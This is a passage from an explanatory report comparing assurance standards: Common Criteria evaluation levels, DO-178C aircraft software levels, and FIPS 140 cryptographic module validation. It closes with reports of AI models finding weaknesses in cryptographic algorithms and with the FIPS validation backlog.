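Many of the numbers are estimates. Evaluators often do not carry out the exploitation phase, and if an early experiment reveals part of a key, they may calculate how long it would take to recover the rest. The developer can challenge the score, and if the developer and evaluators cannot agree, the certification body decides. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months.

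The score is therefore a judgement about the easiest attack that a competent team found in a few months. An easier one may exist, and researchers have found serious flaws in certified chips. To reduce the risk of missing an easier attack, laboratories have to consider a common list of methods, including power analysis and attacks on random number generators, and ENISA encourages them to look for new ones. This kind of testing provides much stronger evidence than a few months of random inputs would, but its value depends on the evaluators' skill.

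A product may also pass with weaknesses that its evaluators know about. FMV's *Scheme Note 22* requires evaluators to report remaining weaknesses only if an attacker one grade above the required level could exploit them.

### Windows 2000 at EAL4

Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars getting Windows 2000 certified at EAL4, and received the certificate in October 2002. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, an operating systems researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued that buyers could learn very little from the certificate about whether Windows was secure. He asked readers to imagine a customer who needs a program that always paints the screen black. A vendor could write a program that very reliably paints the screen red and legitimately have it certified at EAL4, even though it would be useless to that customer.

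The Controlled Access Protection Profile set the requirements for Windows 2000. It was written for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against accidental or casual breaches. The profile warned that it was unsuitable against determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. Shapiro took this to mean that owners should not connect the computer to the internet, use email on it or install software from anyone they did not completely trust. Few Windows 2000 owners could follow that advice, and more evidence would not have helped them. Even an EAL7 evaluation against the same profile would have shown only that the system met requirements written for a less hostile setting.

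Shapiro also criticized EAL4 itself, comparing it to an audit that checks whether the paperwork is complete but never whether the numbers are right. He overstated the problem when he wrote that evaluators did not have to examine the software at all. In a mailing-list discussion of the certificate, a contributor signing as jim (2002) quoted the official description of EAL4, which included analysis of "a subset of the implementation" and an independent search for vulnerabilities. Shapiro's claim that the evaluation produced no measurement of the software's quality was better supported.

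The wording of the documents made misunderstanding more likely. The profile described its setting as "moderate" risk, which *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002) called a form of grade inflation. Shapiro thought people in the Common Criteria community exaggerated the levels slightly because they feared that assurance would otherwise seem impossibly difficult.

Shapiro acknowledged that the profile was the most complete one then available for operating systems, and that commercial Unix-like systems did no better. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, replied that people often overstated what an EAL indicates about security. Jarvis added that Protection Profiles were optional and had not caught on as their designers had probably expected, because writing them took independent groups so much time and effort. This supports Shapiro's main point, because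 without a suitable profile, buyers have to read each Security Target themselves and judge whether its threats and assumptions match their own situation.

### From levels to detailed profiles

NIAP, the US authority, has since moved away from EALs and now accepts only products whose vendors claim conformance with an approved Protection Profile. A group of experts writes the profiles for each type of product. ND iTC (2025), the group for network devices, has members from industry, government agencies, laboratories and universities, and publishes a supporting document alongside its profile.

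The newer profiles come with evaluation activities, which are instructions for checking each requirement. For a rule that locks an account after repeated wrong passwords, they can specify what the evaluator must find in the manual and which test to run. The profiles may also require exact conformance, which means the evaluation cannot go beyond the profile's scope. Two firewalls certified against the same profile have therefore met the same core requirements through the same checks, so they are much easier to compare than two firewalls at EAL4 with different Security Targets.

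International recognition changed in the same direction in September 2014. Countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement had agreed to accept each other's certificates up to EAL4. The new version covers only certificates based on collaborative Protection Profiles, which international groups write, and those up to EAL2, with or without additional requirements for fixing flaws. Members outside Europe therefore have to recognise the Infineon chip's certificate only up to EAL2.

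An authority can compare the results of a prescribed test much more easily than it can check a foreign laboratory's judgement about source code the authority has never seen. But the prescribed tests are less thorough. A NIAP laboratory searches for known vulnerabilities and tests for them, which is closer to AVA_VAN.1 than to the months of original attacks on a smart card chip. A profile also helps only if it fits the product, as Ivanti's untested VPN function showed.

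European vendors can still choose a level without a profile. Combitech's *Current certifications*, a list from a Swedish laboratory and certification body, includes a login product from OpenText at EAL3 with no profile. It also lists the same two Kyocera printers twice at EAL2, once with a profile for office printers and once without. For the reasons Shapiro gave, buyers of products certified without a profile have to read the Security Target.

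### The current rules and what happens when a product changes

The current version of Common Criteria, CC:2022, made exact conformance part of the standard and allowed different parts of a product to have different assurance levels, as in the Infineon chip. Most new evaluations have had to use it since mid-2024. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2023), a laboratory's summary of the deadlines, evaluations with exact conformance can start under the previous version until 31 December 2026. Common Criteria's *Publications* allows vendors to base new Security Targets on older profiles until the end of 2027.

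The Common Criteria Users Forum reported significant difficulties in moving profiles to the new version (CCUF, 2026). It also listed ISO projects to adapt the standard for evaluating AI functions and to apply attack potential to deep learning. In April, ISO (2026) published a new edition of the part that defines the EALs, so the ISO text is now newer than the one on the Common Criteria portal.

The EU scheme, EUCC, grades certificates by the level of vulnerability analysis instead of the EAL. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 correspond to its "substantial" level, and AVA_VAN.3 through AVA_VAN.5 correspond to "high". A buyer can see from the grade roughly how strong an attacker the laboratory considered, but has to read the Security Target to find out what the product protects.

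An EUCC certificate may also help a manufacturer comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that sets security requirements for digital products. According to *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a presentation by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, the certificate may cover only part of a product, whereas the law covers the whole product throughout its life. If so, the manufacturer must close the gap with a new or updated Security Target or Protection Profile before relying on the certificate.

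A certificate applies to one version of a product, which is a problem when the vendor fixes a flaw. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* identifies the certified software as three editions of Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one hotfix. A customer who installed the next security patch would have made their computer safer but would no longer have been running the certified version.

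Common Criteria has procedures, called assurance continuity, for reassessing a certified product when the product changes or new attacks appear. If a change has little effect on security, the vendor submits an analysis of its impact, and the certification body can extend the certificate without a full evaluation. After a major change, a laboratory must evaluate the product again, but it can reuse earlier results that still apply. If the product has not changed, a laboratory can repeat the vulnerability analysis to see whether the product withstands newer attacks.

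Infineon's chip has been through this process. Its December 2025 certificate builds on one from 2024, and the laboratory reused some of the earlier results. The new certificate is valid for five years, but BSI confirms the chip's assurance only as of the day of issue. BSI recommends regular reassessment, for example every year, for anyone who needs up-to-date results. Until the certificate expires, Infineon must watch for vulnerabilities and report any relevant ones to BSI.

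## How does DO-178C grade the development of aircraft software?

A Common Criteria vendor can usually choose its level, but an aircraft manufacturer cannot choose the level of its software. DO-178C attaches a list of objectives to each level, and the developer must meet all the objectives for the level that applies. One objective is to show that the requirements are consistent, and another is to show that the tests have run every statement in the code.

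### From a failed function to a software level

The grading begins before anyone writes code. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as braking or displaying altitude, and work out what would happen if each one failed. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aeroplanes, covers functions of the whole aeroplane, then those of individual systems and pieces of equipment. Engineers have to consider a function working incorrectly as well as not working at all. Pilots can see that a blank altitude display has failed and use another one, but if the display reads 1,000 feet too high, they may fly into a hillside.

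The engineers then put each failure into one of five severity categories. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes a range from "catastrophic" failures that could kill many people and destroy the aircraft to failures with no effect on safety. The worst failure the software could contribute to determines the software's level. The counts in the table come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

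| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Required coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious injury or death for a few people | 69 | 21 | Decision |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 8 | Statement |
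| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

EASA and FAA's *How to consider the Abstraction Layer within the current regulatory framework* (2024) notes that the same category of failure may call for different levels in different types of aircraft, such as a drone and a large airliner.

Rapita's table also prints a failure rate beside each level, such as one in a billion hours for level A, which limits how often the failure may happen to the aircraft from any cause. Engineers can estimate how often two hydraulic pumps will fail on the same flight, because pumps wear out at measurable rates. They have no such figure for software, and no practical test would supply one, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. DO-178C therefore assigns no failure probability to the software itself. A developer who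 meets all 71 objectives has shown that people looked very hard for mistakes, but not that the program fails less than once in a billion hours.

### What each level adds

Published counts of the objectives differ slightly. *Making the Implicit Explicit*, an early NASA paper on DO-178C by Holloway, gives 63 for level C instead of 62. The lower figure fits the final report of the *Explicate '78* project, in which Holloway listed seven objectives that level B adds to level C. The same report supports most of Rapita's figures for independence. It lists 13 objectives that need independence at level B but not at level C, which matches the difference between Rapita's 21 for level B and 8 for level C. Rapita's five for level D seem to consist of two objectives for quality assurance and three for dealing with the authority. Those last three are the same at every level, and without them the figures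 for levels A to D would be 30, 18, 5 and 2.

Developers may meet the objectives through activities other than those DO-178C describes if the authority agrees. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* quotes the official rationale that the committee wanted to avoid prescribing any particular way of developing software.

At level D, the developer mostly has to examine the program from outside, and nobody has to review the source code. The requirements must be accurate, consistent and in agreement with what the aircraft needs. The finished program must meet those requirements, handle abnormal inputs and work on the aircraft's computer.

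Level C has more than twice as many objectives because it also covers the inside of the program. The developer has to write a detailed design, set standards for requirements, design and code, and check that each stage follows from the one before. Level B adds three objectives on compatibility with the target computer, three on whether engineers can verify the requirements, design and code, and a stricter measure of coverage. Level A adds only two objectives, the strictest measure of coverage and a check on any compiler-inserted machine code that matches nothing in the source code.

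The larger difference between levels A and B is who does the checking. Ansys' *What is DO-178C?* defines an objective as needing independence if someone who did not produce the item must verify it. At level C, the engineer who wrote the requirements may also confirm that they match the aircraft's needs, but at level B someone else must do this, because people tend to overlook their own misunderstandings. The second engineer can work for the same company and report to the same manager, so this independence is much weaker than that of a Common Criteria laboratory.

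Holloway's early paper also sorted the objectives by purpose. Of the 71 at level A, 21 directly concerned the correctness of the software, 36 concerned confidence in the evidence of its correctness, and 14 supplied context. At level D the figures were 8, 10 and 8. This sorting was preliminary, but in the final report Holloway concluded that every difference between levels A and B concerned confidence.

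### Following a requirement into the code

Suppose an aircraft must warn its pilots if they descend below 500 feet without lowering the landing gear. The software team receives this system requirement from the engineers who design the aircraft and turns it into a high-level requirement, which states what the software must do. In this case, it must sound the warning when the altitude is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down, or when a pilot presses the test button. Low-level requirements add enough detail to write code from, such as how often to read the altitude and what to do if a reading is missing. Testers write their tests from the requirements rather than the code, since a test based on the code could repeat the programmer's mistake.

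At each step the engineers record which item came from which. A reviewer can follow these links from the requirements to the code and tests to find a requirement that nobody implemented or tested, or follow them in the other direction to find code that serves no requirement. Such code counts as a problem even if it looks harmless. Holloway explains that tests based on requirements may never run it, so nobody knows what it does in flight. For example, a programmer working in the laboratory might have added a command that silences the warning and forgotten to remove it.

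Some requirements appear only during the design. For example, the team may decide that the software should ignore any altitude reading more than half a second old. This rule does not come from any system requirement, and it could be dangerous because the warning might not sound while the altimeter is slow. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement. At every level, the team must report it to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment, who decide whether it creates a new hazard.

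DO-178C assumes that the system requirements already include everything needed for safety, and its objectives are about implementing them correctly. The software team therefore does not have to ask whether 500 feet is the right height. If the aircraft's designers chose the wrong height, the team could meet every objective and still deliver a warning that comes too late.

*Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain* (Holloway, 2015) lists 22 kinds of records for this work: five plans, three sets of standards, six technical items such as the design and the code, and eight kinds of results and reports. Level D omits the standards and the source code from this list. The records are supposed to be unambiguous, complete and consistent, but Holloway found no objective that requires the applicant to demonstrate this directly.

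At every level, the developer must also label each version of each item, control changes and keep enough information to rebuild the program exactly. This includes the compiler version, because a different version may produce slightly different machine code from the same source. Without these controls, the program that was tested could differ slightly from the one on the aircraft.

### How four tests can do the work of eight

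The developer must also measure structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests have exercised. The rule for the landing gear warning shows how the coverage measures differ. The warning should sound if "(A and B) or C" is true, where A means that the aircraft is below 500 feet, B that the gear is not locked down, and C that a pilot is pressing the test button. Each letter is a condition, and the whole expression is a decision.

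Three conditions have eight possible combinations. Modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC, requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: below 500 feet | B: gear not locked down | C: button pressed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Sounds |
| 2 | False | True | False | Silent |
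| 3 | True | False | False | Silent |
| 4 | True | False | True | Sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with n separate conditions generally needs n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. That means four tests instead of eight for three conditions, and 11 instead of 1,024 for ten.

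The lower levels require less. Level C requires statement coverage, which means the tests must run every statement at least once. Test 1 alone would do that if the program consists of this decision and a command to sound the warning. Level B also requires decision coverage, which means every decision must come out both true and false, and tests 1 and 2 would achieve that without anyone pressing the button.

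MC/DC entered the standard as a compromise in the previous version, DO-178B. According to the official rationale that Holloway quotes, the committee wanted developers to explore all the logic of level A software but recognised that trying every combination was impractical. It adopted a method that three aircraft programmes had adapted from electronic hardware testing. The rationale for the lower levels is much less detailed, with statement coverage simply "deemed satisfactory" for level C.

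Developers write tests from the requirements, not to reach a coverage target. They run those tests first, then measure which parts of the code the tests missed. Holloway scorns people who speak of "MC/DC testing", because MC/DC analysis is a check on the tests rather than a kind of test.

Suppose the requirements never mentioned a button, and a programmer added "or C" to try out the loudspeaker. Testers working from the requirements would run tests 1 to 3, which the program would pass with full statement and decision coverage. Only the MC/DC analysis would show that C had never affected the outcome, and someone would have to explain why it was there. The team would then write and test the missing requirement if the button had a proper use, or remove the code if it didn't.

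Full coverage does not prove that the program is correct. If the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "A and (B or C)", all four tests in the table give the same results as before, and they satisfy MC/DC for the faulty program too. But when a pilot presses the test button at 30,000 feet, nothing happens, because A is false. A fifth test covering this case would expose the mistake, but MC/DC does not require one. Measures of coverage also cannot reveal a requirement that nobody thought to write.

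### When a tool or a proof replaces a check

Developers use software tools to write code, run tests and measure coverage, and a faulty tool could undo much of this work. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool, which means showing that it is trustworthy enough for a particular use. It has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The required level depends on the level of the aircraft software and on the harm that the tool could do, as a table in the FAA circular on DO-178C shows:

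| What a faulty tool could do | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the developer also relies on the tool to leave out other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that generates flight code belongs in the top row, and one that measures coverage usually belongs in the bottom row. *What is DO-178C?*, a guide by the programming tool maker AdaCore, describes the work for TQL-1 to TQL-4 as roughly equivalent to the work for software levels A to D. Qualifying a code generator for level A software is therefore about as demanding as developing level A software.

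Developers can avoid the expense of qualifying a tool by checking its output in some other way. They rarely qualify a compiler, for instance, because they test the program it produces. If they change a qualified tool or use it in a different environment, they have to analyse the effect of the change and may have to qualify the tool again.

Another supplement, DO-333, lets applicants meet some objectives with mathematical proof instead of reviews or tests. A test of the landing gear warning tries a few altitudes, while a proof can cover every altitude and every combination of the three conditions. An attempt to prove that the code matched the rule would have failed because of the misplaced brackets. The applicant has to justify the method, including its soundness, meaning that it never reports a property as proved when the property could be false.

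Holloway reports that researchers at the University of York and QinetiQ studied how to argue that proof could be at least as convincing as testing, and that the group writing DO-333 considered their unpublished results. Even with a proof, developers still have to run tests on the target computer, because a proof about source code does not cover compiler mistakes or hardware quirks. And because a proof does not run the program, applicants who rely on proof need other ways to look for unintended code.

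### How the authority reviews the work and what happens after a change

The applicant starts by writing a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which states the software's level and explains how the team will meet each objective. The authority has to agree to the plan, and early agreement matters because some evidence is hard to create afterwards. A team that skipped its design reviews can hold them once the program is finished, but by then it is too late to correct the design before building on it.

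The authority or its designees then usually review the project when the plans are ready, during development, during verification and at the end. They examine only samples of the work. A reviewer may pick one requirement, follow the links to the code and tests, and ask to see the results. Finally, the applicant submits a summary of what the team did, including any departures from the plan, and an index that identifies the exact version of every part.

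If the developer changes the software, the FAA requires a change impact analysis to identify what the change could affect and what the team must verify again. Raising the warning height from 500 to 600 feet would mean updating the requirements, changing the code and repeating the tests linked to them. The team would also need to check for indirect effects, such as on another function that uses the same altitude limit. Assurance under DO-178C is not based on a count of hours without a failure, so the developer does not have to restart one, as Littlewood advised doing after a repair, and can keep any evidence the change does not affect. This saves much work, but it depends on the links being complete and on engineers recognising every indirect effect.

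Old software can stay in use for decades under these rules. The FAA lets a developer modify it under the version of the standard that applied at its first approval, provided the developer has maintained the original plans and tools. Software that met level 2 of the 1985 version, for example, is acceptable at levels B, C and D, but not at level A. Developers may also create new software with processes designed for DO-178B if those processes have no known deficiencies and have already produced approved software at the same level or higher.

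### Could another standard take its place?

Manufacturers sometimes want to use components that another industry developed under its own standard, such as graphics software from a car. Some companies have also complained that DO-178C is inflexible and burdensome. In 2019 the FAA and EASA set up a task force with industry to decide what an alternative standard would have to achieve. EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards to ED-12C/DO-178C and ED-80/DO-254* (2023) lists the resulting 20 criteria, known as the "abstraction layer", which cover electronic hardware as well as software.

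The task force went through the existing standards and asked what developers do, what this achieves and why it is necessary. It then wrote the criteria in terms of what a process achieves. For example, one criterion on unintended functions requires a well-defined way to measure how much of the product the requirements-based checks have covered, for software at levels A to C. It gives structural coverage as an example but does not mention MC/DC, so a standard with a different measure could satisfy it.

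Other criteria deal with planning, requirements, tools, changes and problem reporting. Each is divided into detailed items marked with the levels they apply to. Much as Holloway had done, the task force also sorted the items by whether they show directly that the product behaves as intended or add confidence that the evidence is sound. At levels A and B, the criteria call for independence in every checking step, whereas DO-178C calls for it only for specific objectives.

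The task force tried out the criteria on ISO 26262, a safety standard for electronics in cars, and used the trial to develop a procedure for future assessments. Aviation companies propose a standard, and a working group of companies and authorities compares it with the criteria and lists the gaps. Specialists in the proposed standard advise the group but should not be full members, because they may be biased towards accepting it. If the gaps seem manageable, the authorities and companies study real components and run pilot projects. The authorities would accept the standard only after these steps, in published guidance that also sets out any extra work needed to fill the gaps.

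The criteria are therefore for judging standards, and an applicant cannot use them to get a particular piece of software approved. EASA and the FAA do not plan to apply them within individual certification projects, because different teams could reach different conclusions.

The criteria also assume there are written requirements that specify what the product is meant to do. The task force excluded artificial intelligence and machine learning. It described their problems as going "far beyond the development assurance topics" and called for new methods of "learning assurance".

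## How does FIPS 140 validate a cryptographic module?

A published standard specifies an encryption algorithm's correct output for every input, so the written requirements for a cryptographic module are unusually exact and computers can do much of the checking. These checks cannot establish that the algorithm is hard to break, so FIPS 140 leaves that judgement to people outside the laboratory.

### Where the module ends

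According to NIST's *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3*, the current version is based on an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012). The ISO/IEC standard defines a module by its cryptographic boundary, a perimeter around all its hardware, software and firmware. The vendor decides where to draw this boundary. Apple, for example, has submitted software libraries and the hardware that stores keys in its devices as separate modules.

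A certificate covers only what is inside the module's boundary. NIST's website *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016, still updated) lists a certificate for a software library used by programs written in the Go language. Those programs are outside the boundary, and the certificate gives no assurance about the strength of keys they load into the module. If a bank's program turned each customer's date of birth into a key, the module would encrypt the data correctly, but an attacker would need to try only about 36,500 keys to cover a century of birth dates.

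### What the four levels add

The standard sets requirements in 11 areas, including physical security, authentication and self-tests. The table, based mainly on an overview by the testing laboratory atsec (2019), shows three areas where the levels differ.

| Level | Physical protection | Authentication | Keys that operators enter or remove by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | None required, but the module must keep roles separate | May be unencrypted |
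| 2 | Opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | Operator proves a role or an identity | May be unencrypted |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating, and a response when someone opens a cover | Operator proves an individual identity | Encrypted, sent over a trusted channel or split between several people |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Operator proves identity in more than one way | Same as level 3 |

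Suppose a thief steals a device containing cryptographic keys. At level 2, the thief may get the keys out, but if the owner recovers the device, the broken seal will show that someone opened it. At level 3, opening the cover makes the device erase its unencrypted keys, as the drive maker DataLocker explains in its guide to the levels. The thief might instead try drilling through the side or cooling the device until its sensors stop working. Level 4 devices have defences against both, and Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* recommends them for places where nobody can guarantee physical security.

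A module gets a level in each area, and its overall level is the lowest of them. Apple is seeking level 2 overall for its key storage hardware, with level 3 for physical security. Software on an ordinary computer cannot get above level 2, because it has no enclosure of its own. The Go library is rated level 1, which may be enough on a server in a guarded building.

The FIPS 140 levels mostly grade protective features, whereas the EALs of Common Criteria rate only the evidence. The requirements for evidence also increase somewhat, since level 3 requires more detailed testing by the vendor and level 4 requires more precise design documents, but this is a small part of the difference between levels.

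An older set of FIPS levels relied on Common Criteria evaluations. According to a table by the hardware maker Utimaco (2021), levels 2, 3 and 4 required an operating system evaluated at EAL2, EAL3 and EAL4 respectively. The evaluations used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which Shapiro criticized in the case of Windows 2000. FIPS 140-3 instead directly requires features such as access control and an audit log.

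ISO/IEC states that the cryptographic techniques are identical across all four security levels, so a level 4 device and a level 1 library may both use AES, the most common cipher for bulk data. Someone who found a mathematical way to break AES could read the output of either one.

### A known-answer test

Validation begins with the algorithms. To get a certificate, a module must have at least one NIST-approved algorithm, and a user who wants validated encryption has to run the module in a mode that relies on approved algorithms. Each algorithm also needs its own validation. NIST's server sends inputs to the vendor or laboratory, the module processes them, and the server compares the results with the correct ones. According to an archived NIST page, passing these tests does not by itself make a product compliant.

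The AES standard includes this example, written in hexadecimal, where each pair of characters is one byte:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Key | 000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f |
| Message | 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff |
| Correct output | 69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a |

A tester gives the module a key and a message and compares all 16 bytes of the output with the expected value. A module that produced random bytes would have a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing, so a match is strong evidence that the module handled this input correctly.

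Passing a test is weaker evidence about other inputs. AES replaces bytes using a fixed table of 256 entries, and one encryption with a 128-bit key takes 200 lookups, including those that prepare the key. If a programmer mistyped one entry and the lookups behave like random draws, the chance that a single test never uses the wrong entry is (255/256)²⁰⁰, or about 46 percent. The chance that ten tests all miss it is about 1 in 2,500. NIST's tests use many inputs, including long chains in which each output becomes the next input, so they should catch such a mistake.

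Known-answer tests would almost certainly miss a deliberate trap, such as one message that makes the module reveal its key. Random tests of the firewall with a secret 64-bit number have the same weakness. Known-answer tests also do not measure how long the calculation takes or how much power it uses, and either can reveal a key.

The test cannot measure the strength of the algorithm either. If a cipher added the key to the message, anyone who knew one message and its encrypted form could subtract to get the key. A module implementing that cipher would still pass if it followed the specification, for example by outputting 12 for a key of 7 and a message of 5.

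### Self-tests and randomness

The module has to repeat some of these checks in use. When it starts, it checks that its code has not changed. Under FIPS 140-3, it runs a known-answer test on each algorithm before first using it. When it creates a pair of keys for digital signatures, it signs something with the private key and verifies the signature with the public key. If a check fails, the module stops providing cryptographic services. Self-tests are good at catching accidental damage, such as a faulty memory chip. They protect less well against an attacker who can rewrite the software, since that attacker may be able to rewrite the tests too.

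A random number generator needs a different kind of assessment. Most modules use an algorithm to expand a short, unpredictable seed into a long series of numbers. A tester can check the algorithm by supplying a fixed seed and comparing the output with the known answer. But the real seed comes from a physical source, such as electrical noise, so there is no correct value to compare it with.

NIST's guidance has tied the assessment of this source to the publication SP 800-90B since 2019, according to a newsletter from atsec (2019). SP 800-90B measures unpredictability as min-entropy, −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the most likely output. A fair coin toss has one bit, because −log₂ 0.5 = 1. A binary source that produces a 1 60 percent of the time has 0.737 bits per output. If the outputs are independent, a module needs at least 348 of them to collect 256 bits of min-entropy.

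Estimating p from samples is not enough, because the dishonest manufacturer in the earlier example, who encrypted 0, 1, 2, 3 with a secret key, would get nearly perfect scores. The vendor therefore also has to explain why the physical source is unpredictable, and the examiners have to judge the explanation. This judgement resembles a Common Criteria evaluation much more than a known-answer test. Some validated modules have turned out to have flawed random number generators.

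### Laboratory testing and government review

An accredited laboratory then tests the whole module against a published list of requirements. The list comes from another international standard, ISO/IEC 24759, as modified by NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)*. For each requirement, it specifies what the vendor must supply and what the tester must do. For example, the vendor of a level 3 device describes how the device responds when someone opens its cover, and the tester opens the cover to see whether the device erases its keys.

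Two laboratories working from the same list should reach similar results, which is also the aim of the newer Protection Profiles. Testers do not have to spend months inventing attacks, as evaluators of smart card chips do. A FIPS 140 certificate is therefore better evidence that a module has the required protections than that those protections would stop a skilled attacker.

The laboratory sends its report to the government programme with a signed letter recommending validation. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the next steps. Reviewers first look for obvious problems, which the laboratory has to address. They then review the documents in detail and send more comments, and the laboratory may have to run further tests. After a final review, NIST assigns a certificate number and adds the module to its public list. The Go library's certificate lasts until November 2031.

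### Who judges the algorithm?

ISO/IEC has an "approval authority" judge algorithms on their mathematical merits, without testing modules. For FIPS 140, this authority is NIST. The laboratory only has to confirm that an algorithm is on NIST's list and that the module implements it correctly.

No one can prove that NIST's approved ciphers are secure, so NIST relies on public cryptanalysis, which Schneier called the best test of a cipher. It chose AES this way in 2000, after an open competition with 15 candidates.

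A recent case shows the process working well. NIST was considering HAWK, a digital signature method, as a post-quantum standard, meaning one designed to resist attack by quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with one of the company's AI models, that significantly weakens HAWK. The model spent about 60 hours on the research, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK was still a candidate, so no production system depended on it.

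The same model improved an attack on a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. Cryptanalysts study shortened versions to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this was an ideal time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis because so many new standards are under consideration. He hoped the algorithms that survived would deserve more confidence.

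NIST also removes algorithms from use when it expects them to become unsafe. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing algorithms that a large quantum computer could break. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate two of the most widely used families, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, at all approved key sizes after 2030. Announcing the change years ahead gives vendors much more time to plan than they would have after an unexpected mathematical discovery.

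### The joint statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

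According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed". A module that uses one of the affected algorithms could have passed every known-answer test and earned its certificate with no mistake by the laboratory or NIST, and still have been weaker than everyone believed. Its security level would not matter, because the techniques are the same at all four levels. The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell which certificates are affected, if any.

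Such a weakness also affects every module that uses the algorithm. A buyer who chose modules from two vendors, in case one had made a programming mistake, would still be exposed if both used the same weak algorithm. Hybrid key exchange offers better protection, because two computers agree on a shared secret using both an older and a post-quantum algorithm, and combine the results so that an attacker has to break both. Ivezic reports that NIST has confirmed a way to validate this under FIPS 140. The benefit depends on the two algorithms not failing for the same reason, as with the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli discussed.

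The discovery does not show that NIST should have left the judgement to laboratories, because a few engineers with a few months could hardly have found what cryptographers around the world had missed for years. Anthropic describes its tests as part of the normal process, in which "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". But that trust depends on who has tried, and an algorithm that survived decades of human attempts may not survive those of an AI model built in 2026. It also depends on people reporting the weaknesses they find, which a hostile government would have good reason not to do.

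### When a security patch costs a module its validation

Moving to new algorithms requires new modules, and each needs a certificate. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, security engineer Ryan Hurst (2026) counted the validated modules that supported the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. In December 2026, there were 23 among 854 FIPS 140-3 records, and only 14 of the 23 covered ML-DSA.

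OpenSSL, a free library that many products use for encryption, added both standards in April 2025. Its FIPS module received its certificate about 19 months later, in November 2026. Companies that build products on OpenSSL must then include the validated version and test it. If a customer's product has an older copy built in, updating the computer's separate copy of OpenSSL doesn't help, because the product keeps using its own.

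As in Common Criteria, a certificate covers an exact version. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* advises customers to check that the certificate matches the software they have installed, not just the product's name. So if a vendor fixes a flaw in a validated module, customers who must use validated cryptography have to wait for NIST to approve the change before installing it.

NIST regards non-validated cryptography as giving data no protection, so until the corrected module is validated, it would officially count for less than the faulty one. NIST has a shorter procedure for changes that only fix a known vulnerability, but the vendor still needs a laboratory and a government review. Vendors can reduce the problem by drawing a small boundary around the module. They can then fix mistakes in code outside it, such as the code that reads network messages, without affecting the certificate.

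The laboratory tests a software module on particular operating systems, and adding another to the tested list takes a separate submission. A vendor or user may be allowed to declare that the module also works elsewhere, but Hurst points out that the module is then running outside the tested configuration.

### How long is the queue?

Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reported that only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3 by February 2024, about two years after the programme began accepting modules under that standard. NIST allowed provisional validation for modules submitted before 2024, but Lawlor (2025), in a presentation at an OpenSSL conference, judged that this had not shortened waiting times much. Lawlor estimated that the whole programme had about 15 staff and said it aimed to clear its queue by mid-2026.

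| | September 2025 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Modules in laboratory testing | 243 | 226 |
| Modules in government review | 236 | 181 |

The 2025 figures come from Lawlor, and the later ones from NIST and its *Modules In Process List*. The number of modules in government review fell by almost a quarter. Only 13 were waiting for their detailed review to start, and nine had reached that stage since late October. The other four had waited since 2025, possibly because the laboratory had not paid NIST's fee. The wait for a reviewer is therefore now usually short.

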